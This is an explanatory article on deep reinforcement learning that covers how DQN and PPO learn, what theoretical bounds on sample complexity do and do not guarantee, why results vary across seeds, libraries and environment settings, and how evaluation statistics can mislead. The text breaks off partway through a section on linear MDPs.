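# Why Deep Reinforcement Learning Succeeds in Some Environments and Fails in Others, and Whether Theory Can Bound Its Performance

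## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what would a bound on its performance say?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. A program, the *agent*, takes an action in its surroundings, the *environment*, and receives a new situation and a number, the *reward*. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers have used deep RL to play Atari games and Go, control robots, reduce the energy that data centres use for cooling, and train language models to reason. However, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) point out in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that the same algorithms that reach superhuman scores in some environments learn nothing in others. A good theory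 would predict, with proof, which environments an algorithm will succeed in. Such a proof could establish several different things, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

### A corridor to solve by hand

Picture a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with an exit to the left of cell 1 and a goal to the right of cell 3. The agent starts in cell 1 and moves one place left or right at each step. Reaching the goal pays a reward of 1; the exit pays nothing. Either one ends the *episode*, meaning one complete attempt, and so does the third step, wherever the agent then stands. (The layout adapts an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*.)

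The cells, the exit and the goal are the *states*. The states, the two actions, the rules of movement, the rewards and the starting point together form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an environment. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon*, T, which is 3 here. The total reward in one episode is the *return*. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The corridor example has no discounting.

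A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *random policy* picks every action with equal probability, so in the corridor it goes right with probability 1/2 at each step. Only the sequence right, right, right reaches the goal in time, so the random policy has an expected return of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The optimal policy always goes right and has a return of 1.

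The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a particular action now and following a given policy afterwards. It is easiest to work out backwards from the last step. In cell 3 with one step left, going right is worth 1. In cell 2 with two steps left, going right leads to cell 3, where the random policy goes right half the time, so the move is worth 1/2. In cell 1 with three steps left, going right is worth 1/4, because the policy must then go right twice more. Going left is worth 0 anywhere on this path, because too few steps would remain to reach the reward.

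| Position | Steps left | Right, then random play | Right, then optimal play | Left, then either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that knew only the random-play column and always took the action with the larger value would go right every time, which is optimal, even though those values assume that actions are chosen at random. The *effective horizon* builds on this. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before it can use random play to evaluate the rest.

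### How DQN and PPO learn

The random policy's Q-function along the corridor's path fits in a table of six numbers. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, so no table could hold an entry for every possible picture. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs values or action probabilities. What the network learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Theorists call this *function approximation*.

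Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a Q-function. At each step the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one; the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The agent stores each transition (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) in a memory. The algorithm then draws 32 transitions at random from that memory and moves the network's estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

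$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the network currently estimates it. The random draws break up runs of nearly identical screens. They also dampen a feedback loop in which an agent that currently prefers going left trains mostly on the left side of the screen. With the same settings for seven Atari games, DQN beat all earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. The 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, played 49 games. It computed the target from a frozen copy of the network, refreshed only now and then, so that the target did not shift with every update.

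Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). It runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average from that state. In cell 1 the random policy averages 1/8 and going right is worth 1/4, so going right has an advantage of +1/8 and going left has −1/8. PPO makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction. With that fraction at 20%, the best setting in the paper, the incentive to make going right more likely disappears once its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent then collects a fresh batch. On seven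 simulated robot tasks, scaled so that the random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the agent far worse than random.

DQN's target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Learning from one's own estimates is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0. When the agent first reaches the goal, the value of going right in cell 3 rises towards 1. A later update raises the value in cell 2 because the value in cell 3 has risen, and a still later one raises the value in cell 1. Errors spread backwards in the same way, one cell at a time. In a table, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that updating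 a network at one state can shift its values at others, including the estimate used as the target. PPO also bootstraps, though less centrally, when it uses a learned value function to estimate advantages.

Both algorithms explore at random. DQN takes some actions arbitrarily, and PPO samples from its own action probabilities. *Strategic exploration* steers the agent towards whatever it has tried least, for example by adding a bonus to the reward for rarely tried actions. If the corridor is lengthened to 20 cells and 20 steps, a coin-tossing agent reaches the goal in about one episode in a million (2²⁰), and needs some 727,000 episodes for an even chance of succeeding once. For R-MAX, a strategic algorithm that treats untried actions as if they gave the maximum reward, Laidlaw and colleagues give a bound of states × actions × horizon in deterministic environments, which here is 22 × 2 × 20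 = 880 steps. Most theory concerns strategic exploration, although most deep RL in use explores at random.

### What a bound states

The *sample complexity* of an algorithm is the amount of interaction it needs to find a good policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

$$N = \min\{\, n : \mathbb{P}(J(\pi^n) = J^*) \ge 1/2 \,\}.$$

Here πⁿ is the policy that the algorithm returns after n steps, J(πⁿ) is that policy's expected return, and J* is the best expected return any policy can achieve. The sample complexity N is the smallest number of steps after which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. The chance comes from the algorithm's own randomness, so we can estimate N by training several times and taking the median number of steps needed.

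Theorists more often ask for a nearly optimal policy with high probability, a standard they call *probably approximately correct* (PAC). *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the usual form. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC for a class of environments if, for every environment M in the class,

$$\mathbb{P}(V_M^{\hat\pi} \ge V_M^* - \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where V is the expected return in M, of the returned policy π̂ on the left and of an optimal policy on the right. In words: whichever environment of the class the agent faces, with probability at least 1 − δ it ends up with a policy whose expected return is at most ε below the best possible. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the corridor agent must reach an expected return of at least 0.9, and training may fail to deliver this at most 5% of the time. About those failures the definition is silent; the return there could be zero.

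Papers also differ in what they count as sample complexity, so their figures may not be comparable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) counts episodes. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses Kakade's 2003 definition, which counts every step, however late in training, on which the agent's policy is more than ε below optimal.

A *worst-case bound* holds for every environment in a class, so the hardest one determines it. For deterministic environments with two actions and three steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that some algorithm always has at least an even chance of succeeding within 12 steps of interaction, by trying half of the eight possible action sequences at three steps each. They also prove that no algorithm can get below 9 in all such environments. An *instance-dependent bound* uses properties of one particular environment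 as well as its size. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) shows why this matters with two environments of equal size. One is a tree in which a single path gives far more reward than any other, and a few episodes should be enough to identify it. In the other, all actions give exactly the same reward, but the agent does not know this, so it has to measure all of them precisely before it can confidently declare any policy nearly optimal.

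Every policy in the second environment is optimal, so an algorithm could stop at once, return any policy, and be right. The environment is therefore trivial by the even-chance definition. It is hard under the PAC standard because the same algorithm must also be right in other environments that look identical at first. Only the PAC standard requires knowing that a policy is good as well as finding it.

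A bound is *valid* if the true figure never exceeds it and *tight* if the true figure comes close. Twelve steps and a million steps are both valid bounds for the corridor. Showing that a bound is tight takes a second theorem, a *lower bound*, which proves that no algorithm could do much better. Al-Marjani and colleagues proved the first instance-dependent lower bound for the PAC problem that covers every environment with finite lists of states and actions and a fixed horizon. They also showed that an existing algorithm, PEDEL, comes close to it. But PEDEL lists every policy, and even the 20-cell corridor has more than a million policies. A bound is *vacuous* if it is valid but rules nothing out, such as a guarantee that the corridor agent's return will be at least 0.

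### Three failures and three kinds of promise

Deep RL can go wrong in at least three ways, and a theorem that excludes one of them may leave the others untouched.

The agent may never learn the task. In the 20-cell corridor, a coin-tossing agent will probably see no reward in its first hundred thousand episodes, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. A bound on learning, meaning an upper limit on sample complexity, addresses this failure if the limit is no larger than the number of samples available.

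Training may become unstable. Value estimates can grow without limit, or oversized updates can leave the agent with a worse policy than the random one it started from, as happened on one robot task when Schulman and colleagues trained without clipping or any other penalty. A *convergence result*, a proof that the estimates or the policy settle down as training goes on, would help here. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, has such a proof when it stores its values in a table. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists among the field's practical pitfalls the belief that this carries over to neural networks. Basic policy-gradient methods, the family from which PPO descends, provably converge for many kinds of policy, according to Murphy, but only to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. Suppose the corridor's exit gave a reward of 0.1. An agent that always went left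 would receive 0.1, and a slight tendency to go right would lower its return. Training could therefore settle on that policy for good, in which case it would be stable but the agent would not have learned to reach the reward of 1 three steps away.

Finally, a trained agent may fail later because its environment changes, which researchers call *distribution shift*. "Always go right" is optimal until somebody swaps the exit and the goal, after which it earns nothing. Theorems about sample complexity and convergence don't rule this out, because they concern the environment in which the agent trained. The relevant guarantee is a bound on how well a fixed policy performs in a stated environment after training ends. Repeated testing can provide a simple bound. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes would pass 300 independent tests in a row less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so 300 passes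 without a failure are good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, whatever algorithm produced the policy. This inference covers only episodes of the kind tested. Steier describes a more refined tool, the *policy certificate*, which uses the data to bound how far a policy falls short of the optimum. The operator deploys the policy only once that bound drops below a chosen tolerance.

### Guarantees and predictions

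Even a valid bound on the right failure may predict performance poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 155 deterministic environments from three standard benchmarks (Atari games, the platform-style games of Procgen and the small mazes of MiniGrid), each small enough for a computer to list every state. For each environment, they calculated several published bounds and ran PPO and DQN for five million steps. The table compares four ways to estimate PPO's sample complexity, over the environments that PPO solved. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty, and 0 would mean that their order was unrelated to the right one. The table also gives the median factor by which each estimate was too high or too low.

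| Estimate of PPO's sample complexity | Rank correlation | Median factor off |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Effective-planning-window bound | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Strategic-exploration bound | 0.26 | 20 |
| DQN's measured result | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The *effective planning window* is the number of steps ahead whose rewards an agent must consider to choose well. The bound based on it is off by five orders of magnitude but still ranks the environments by difficulty fairly well, which is possible because multiplying every estimate by 100,000 leaves their order unchanged. The bound could help someone choose the easier of two environments, but not decide how much computing time to buy. The strategic-exploration bound gives estimates of roughly the right size but is little help in predicting which environment is harder.

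None of these bounds guarantees anything about PPO, because each is a theorem about a different algorithm. Applying one to PPO only gives a forecast, which should be judged by how accurate such forecasts have been. By that measure, the best predictor in the table is DQN's results, which involve no theorem and come within a factor of about two of PPO's. But that comparison leaves out the environments PPO failed to solve. DQN solved 117 of the 155 environments, PPO solved 95, and at least one of the two solved 119, so DQN succeeded in 24 where PPO did not. Predicting that PPO would solve every environment DQN solved would have been wrong for about one in five of them.

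## How uneven and unreliable are deep reinforcement learning results?

The comparisons above treated PPO's result in each environment as a single number, but training PPO twice on the same task can give very different results. Before asking why an algorithm fails in an environment, researchers have to rule out an unlucky run or faulty code.

### The same training run, repeated

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In deep RL it determines the network's initial weights and the randomness in the agent's actions, so a new seed gives a different but equally valid run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a practitioner's account, gives the example of Pendulum, in which the agent must balance a rod upright. The state is three numbers, the action is one, and the reward rises as the rod gets closer to vertical. Three of the ten runs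 failed, though they differed only in their seed. Irpan also describes another group's published plot for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost no reward.

Supervised learning, where a network fits a fixed set of labelled examples, rarely varies this much. Irpan attributes the difference to RL agents collecting their own training data. An agent that happens to find reward early gets better data and improves faster, while one that finds none increasingly predicts that any change in its behaviour will fail. The variation also makes bugs hard to find. Irpan expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but several bugs stretched the work to six. He wrote that when an agent does no better than random, he can't tell whether the cause is a bug, a bad setting or bad luck.

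In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a standard test put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 0.0016. Irpan notes that getting such a result takes careful selection of seeds. But readers of a published average can't see whether anyone selected the runs, and Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only their best few. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep RL paper it reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

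### Settings and code

Henderson and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time, with five runs of two million steps each. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO averaged a return of 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 33 times as much, by a standard measure of the distance between policies, which suggests that training had become unstable. With the settings held fixed, three published implementations of TRPO averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

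The problem persisted eight years later. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran PPO from five popular software libraries on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Half of all runs with three of the libraries beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% with the other two. Hundal and colleagues suspect critical bugs in the weaker pair.

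The three better libraries still differed significantly on nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced the differences in three of these games to the time limit on episodes. Two of the libraries ended every episode after 108,000 frames, while the third let episodes run longer. In Atlantis, the third library averaged 2.09 million points, against 0.88 and 0.95 million for the others, but its average fell to 0.85 million under the same time limit. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

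Such details can change scientific conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the best settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, but used a different library's implementation of the algorithm. Two of the three conclusions they checked did not hold.

### The environment in the theorem and the environment in the code

A time limit is part of the environment, so the libraries in the Atlantis comparison gave their agents different problems under the same name. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that this is common. Researchers define algorithms for an MDP but test them on software, and seldom state which parts of the software correspond to the MDP's states, actions, rewards and transition rules.

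Atari shows how loose the correspondence can be. It is natural to call each screen a state. But a single screen shows where a ball is and not which way it is moving, so the next screen depends on more than the present one and the Markov property fails. The usual remedy has several steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames.
2. The software merges the last two of those frames into one image, keeping the larger value of each pixel.
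3. The network receives the four most recent merged images as its "state".

This input spans 16 frames, about a quarter of a second of play, but omits half of them. It also omits anything that happened earlier and is no longer visible. Castro therefore classes Atari as a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent has incomplete information about the true state. When he changed the number of repeated or stacked frames, DQN's performance changed substantially. In a true MDP, older frames would add no useful information.

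Most implementations also clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that one set of settings can serve games with very different scores. An agent trained this way can't distinguish a 1-point event from a 1,000-point one. Discounting also makes the agent's training objective differ from the score researchers report. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full value in training, but it counts in full towards the published score.

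Libraries have different defaults for some of these choices. In games with several lives, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end the training episode when the agent loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue until the game is over. Castro found that this option alone can greatly change DQN's results. The two versions are also different MDPs, with different horizons and possibly different optimal policies, so a bound computed for one may not hold for the other.

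### What five seeds can show

Suppose an algorithm solves a task in 70% of runs, earning a return of 1, and earns 0 in the rest, much like Irpan's agent on Pendulum. Its true mean return is 0.7, which no single run produces. A laboratory that trains five seeds has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing five successes and reporting that the algorithm always works. If two laboratories each train the same algorithm on the same task with five seeds, there is a 30% chance that their means will differ by 0.4 or more.

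A *confidence interval* shows some of this uncertainty. One way to calculate it, the *bootstrap*, draws five results at random from the five observed, allowing repeats, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means form the interval. For four successes and one failure, scored as 1 and 0, the mean is 0.8 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 1. But five successes give an interval of zero width, because every redraw is the same, even though an algorithm that fails 45% of the time would produce five successes in about one of every twenty sets of five runs.

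When a benchmark contains many games, the way their scores are summarised can change which algorithm ranks higher. For example, two algorithms might each be run five times on four games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. If algorithm A scores 0.5 in 19 runs and 20 in the last, while algorithm B scores 0.8 every time, A has the higher mean, 1.48 against 0.8, because of one run. The *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of each algorithm's 20 results, is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B.

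Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, introduced this measure to deep RL after an unusually large experiment. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, per game. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the results to see what a laboratory with fewer runs might have reported.

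The usual summary, the median score across games, needed some 50 to 100 runs to become reliable and was biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed by 0.03 from the median of all 100, while SPR's entire lead over another algorithm, DrQ, was 0.08. Interquartile means gave much narrower confidence intervals. On Procgen, whose levels are randomly generated, several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. Some other gains came from reporting an agent's best score during training instead of its final one.

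Interquartile means can hide unreliability. If B had scored 0 in five of its 20 runs, its interquartile mean would still be 0.8, because the calculation discards the lowest five runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would show the failures.

These tools are now easy to use, and Hundal and colleagues and Castro both report intervals of this kind. Running enough seeds is still expensive: Agarwal and colleagues put five runs on some 50 Atari games, at the standard length, at more than 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. The number needed follows from a standard formula. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ between two algorithms, each needs about

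$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the cost. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, measured a σ of about 0.05. There a gain of five percentage points needs 16 seeds per version, and a gain of two points about 99.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight environments. The average interval was about four times as wide with two seeds as with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

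Some of the spread between seeds comes from testing the trained agents on too few episodes. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured this noise in a grid-world benchmark by testing the same trained networks repeatedly. It accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for networks with memory and 37% for networks without. Most of the variance therefore came from some agents learning better policies than others. Even so, in 8 of 30 runs with memory networks, changing only the test episodes changed whether the network was judged to have learned the task.

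Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't make the algorithm reliable. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs with the same seed produced identical agents, while the returns from five runs with different seeds varied by 7% around their mean.

### Rankings with little data and with much

Even with unlimited seeds, which of two algorithms performs better may depend on how long both train. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that research on learning from little data has overlooked this. Researchers compared their new methods with algorithms that lead after 200 million frames, assuming that these would also be the strongest after 100,000 steps.

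Her theoretical argument uses *regret*, the total return an agent loses over K episodes compared with acting optimally throughout. Suppose the agent estimates its Q-function as a weighted sum of d features. For a fixed horizon, and leaving out constants and logarithms, an earlier theorem gives the best guarantee possible as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K.$$

The first term comes from having to learn d weights. The second term depends on I, which measures how badly the features fit the environment, an error that further training can't remove. Take a large model with d = 100 and a perfect fit (I = 0), and a small one with d = 25 and I = 0.1. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 10,000 for the large model and 7,500 for the small one. After a million, it gives 100,000 and 525,000. The small model is ahead until episode 22,500.

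Korkmaz proves that such reversals must occur for suitable choices of d and I. The proof concerns weighted sums of features and the hardest environments in a class, so it shows that rankings can reverse without showing that they do so for neural networks on Atari. For that she ran seven relatives of DQN on both budgets. C51, QRDQN and IQN learn the whole distribution of possible returns, which requires more data than learning the average, and algorithms of this type lead at 200 million frames. The *dueling* network, from 2016, is simpler. It estimates how good a state is and, separately, how much better or worse each action is. These are the scores after 100,000 steps, with human play at 1:

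| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Omitting the dueling network from comparisons made DrQ's improvement look larger. DrQ adds image augmentation to a dueling network, and its paper originally reported an 82% gain over Rainbow, which combines several DQN improvements, in a version adapted to limited training data. Korkmaz finds that DrQ gains only 11% over the dueling network alone. When Agarwal and colleagues reran DrQ, they got lower scores, which the dueling network beats by 15%.

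The evidence for a reversal is stronger than the evidence that the dueling network is the best choice with little data. The dueling network leads on the median and the 20th percentile but comes third on the mean. Korkmaz also took the settings for all seven algorithms from the DrQ paper, which may favour the dueling network because DrQ is built on it. Tuning has overturned a result on this benchmark before. Castro recounts that a method called SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow until other researchers tuned Rainbow for the small amount of data. IQN is clearer evidence of a reversal, since it belongs to the family that leads with much data but comes sixth of seven on all three measures with little data.

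The choice of games can also change a ranking. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that their order could change dramatically. He recommends analysing games individually instead of relying on a single overall score. This is hard to do with five seeds, because Agarwal and colleagues obtained precise intervals by pooling runs from many games.

### One configuration for many tasks

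An algorithm that works across very different tasks without adjustment is important evidence that results don't always depend heavily on settings. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and trains its policy on imagined sequences from that model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* and tested it with one configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains.

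| Domain | Tasks | Compared with specialised algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Ahead |
| Atari 100k | 26 | Ahead of all but one |
| Procgen | 16 | Level with the best |
| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 30 | Ahead, with a tenth of the data |
| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | Ahead |
| Robot control from images | 20 | Ahead |
| BSuite (tests of specific skills) | 23 | Ahead |
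| Minecraft diamonds | 1 | First success without human data |

DreamerV3 also beat PPO with fixed settings in every domain. Part of the explanation is that it handles differences of scale automatically. Where DQN cuts rewards to 1, DreamerV3 compresses large values with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1),$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the two remain distinguishable. It also divides returns by their typical range when that range is large, but leaves small returns alone, so that it doesn't amplify noise when rewards are rare. Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each proved critical on some tasks and made little difference on others. That fits the earlier pattern, in which a setting that rescued one task did nothing for the next: much of what researchers tuned by hand was compensation for differences of scale.

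Minecraft is the strictest test, because DreamerV3 used its default settings without tuning for the game. Collecting a diamond requires a sequence of 12 items and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, and no other algorithm in the comparison found any. However, the experiment followed earlier work in changing how the game handles breaking blocks, because an agent that picks actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.

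*TransDreamerV3* (2025), a later variant, describes the original as solving the diamond task only occasionally and suggests a lack of long-term memory as the cause. Both accounts can be true, because the first counts an agent as successful if it finds a diamond once during training, and such an agent may still fail in most episodes.

### How much failure remains

No study has divided deep RL's failures into those caused by measurement, tuning and the environment, but the comparison of five PPO libraries gives a rough estimate for one algorithm on Atari. More than 85% of runs with the two weaker libraries fell short of the human tester, compared with half of runs with the three better ones. Better code would therefore have prevented at least 40% of the weaker libraries' shortfalls without changing the games or settings.

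A stronger algorithm fails on fewer games. Irpan reports that Rainbow passed human level on over 40 of 57 Atari games, though Agarwal and colleagues point out that those scores came from a single run. One version of PPO failing on a game is therefore poor evidence that deep RL cannot master it.

Some failures persist across seeds and libraries, so running more seeds would only measure them more precisely. None of the five PPO implementations could solve Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games with very sparse rewards. The agent in these games is in much the same position as the coin-tosser in the 20-cell corridor. PPO and DQN also both failed to solve 36 of Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 small environments.

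## What do worst-case theorems guarantee, and why do they say little about practice?

The *combination lock* is theorists' standard model of very sparse rewards. In one example, the lock has 20 positions and four actions at each. One action moves the agent to the next position, and the other three send it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward is a 1 for taking the right action at all 20 positions.

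A random policy opens this lock about once in 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) episodes and needs about 760 billion episodes for a 50% chance of opening it at least once. The strategic algorithm R-MAX needs at most 1,680 steps, or 84 episodes. This is the same bound as in the 20-cell corridor, calculated here as 21 states (the 20 positions and the dead end) × 4 actions × 20 steps.

### How optimism opens the lock

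R-MAX gets more out of a failed episode than DQN or PPO does. Those two learn from reward, and every failed episode pays 0, whether the agent went wrong at position 1 or position 20. R-MAX also records where each action led, and its optimism about untried actions makes it plan a route towards them:

1. At position 1 all four actions are untried, so the agent picks any of them. Suppose it lands in the dead end.
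2. The actions there are untried too, so it tries them. None of them pays or leads out, and R-MAX now rates the dead end as worthless.
3. In the next episode the agent tries a different action at position 1. Once an action leads to position 2, the untried actions there become the most attractive.

Until the lock opens, the agent takes at least one action per episode that it has never tried in that state. There are 21 × 4 = 84 state-action pairs, so the lock takes at most 84 episodes to open. Because the agent solves the positions one at a time, the numbers of options add (4 + 4 + 4…) instead of multiplying (4 × 4 × 4…).

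If the environment is partly random, trying an action once reveals little about its value. Algorithms then estimate each action's value with a margin of error and choose the action whose range has the highest upper end. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) calls this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. A common version adds a bonus to each estimate proportional to 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, so the bonus halves when the number of tries quadruples.

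Optimism has had some success in practice. AlphaGo and AlphaZero used bonuses of this type to decide which moves to examine in their tree search. But Vernade and colleagues find little, if any, work connecting the principled methods to the heuristics that deep RL mostly uses to explore.

### The hardest deterministic environment

The lock is far from the worst case for a strategic algorithm. The limits of 12 and 9 steps that Laidlaw and colleagues prove for two actions and three steps are a special case of their theorem for all deterministic environments. With A actions and T steps, some algorithm always achieves a sample complexity of

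$$N \le T \left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2} A^T \right\rceil,$$

and for every algorithm there is an environment in which

$$N \ge T \left( \left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2} A^T \right\rceil - 1 \right).$$

The upper bound again comes from trying a randomly chosen half of the possible action sequences. Every episode starts in the same state and nothing afterwards is random, so a policy amounts to a fixed sequence of T actions. There are Aᵀ such sequences, and a random half of them has at least a 50% chance of including an optimal one.

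The lower bound comes from a problem in which exactly one sequence gives a reward. A failed attempt rules out that sequence but doesn't show which of the others is rewarded. After n attempts the algorithm can still name one untried sequence as its final answer, so its chance of being right, averaged over all possible placements of the reward, is at most (n + 1)/Aᵀ. This reaches 1/2 only when n is at least Aᵀ/2 − 1. Some placement must be at least as hard as the average, so the same bound holds in the worst case.

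Kakade (2021) draws this environment as a tree in which each action leads down a new branch and a single leaf holds the reward. He points out that data can't be reused as in supervised learning, where one set of labelled examples can score every candidate rule. In the tree, an episode tests one leaf. The tree and the lock offer exactly the same number of action sequences:

| | Lock | Tree |
|---|---|---|
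| Action sequences | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| States in which the agent acts | 21 | 367 billion |
| Steps to try half of all sequences | 11 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Strategic bound, in steps | 1,680 | 29 trillion |

In the tree, the strategic bound is worse than blindly trying half the sequences. R-MAX needs so much less experience on the lock because a trillion sequences pass through only 21 states, so what the agent learns in one episode applies to billions of other sequences.

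### When the states are too many to count

Theorists understand small environments very well. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner has a *generative model*, a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. For the hardest environment with S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of optimal then takes roughly

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$$

samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a simple method, which estimates the environment's rules and plans with them, matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) removed the logarithms for one version of the problem, leaving only constant factors. With γ = 0.99, where the total discounted reward can reach 100, and ε = 1, the formula gives 84 million samples for an environment the size of the lock.

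The lower bound and the matching guarantee both grow in proportion to the number of states. An Atari screen can show 128³³⁶⁰⁰ different pictures, a number with about 70,800 digits. Most never occur in a game, but for many real environments nobody knows how many states do occur. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes had to shorten the episodes to list every state. Even 10 million states, with 10 actions and 100-step episodes, give a strategic bound of 10 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as PPO and DQN had in their experiment.

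Counting also stops being useful for exploration. If almost every screen is new, N(s, a) is almost always 0, and the bonus is equally large everywhere. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) bases several impossibility proofs on environments where a learner is unlikely to see the same state twice.

### Structure in place of a state count

An agent that has learned to avoid cars in one lane of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, can apply this in the next lane. A tabular method treats the two lanes as unrelated. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, use this example to introduce the assumptions theorists use to describe such similarities, and ask whether anyone can measure them in practice.

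The simplest assumption is the *linear MDP*. It supposes a known list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), that describes each state and action so well that

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s').$$

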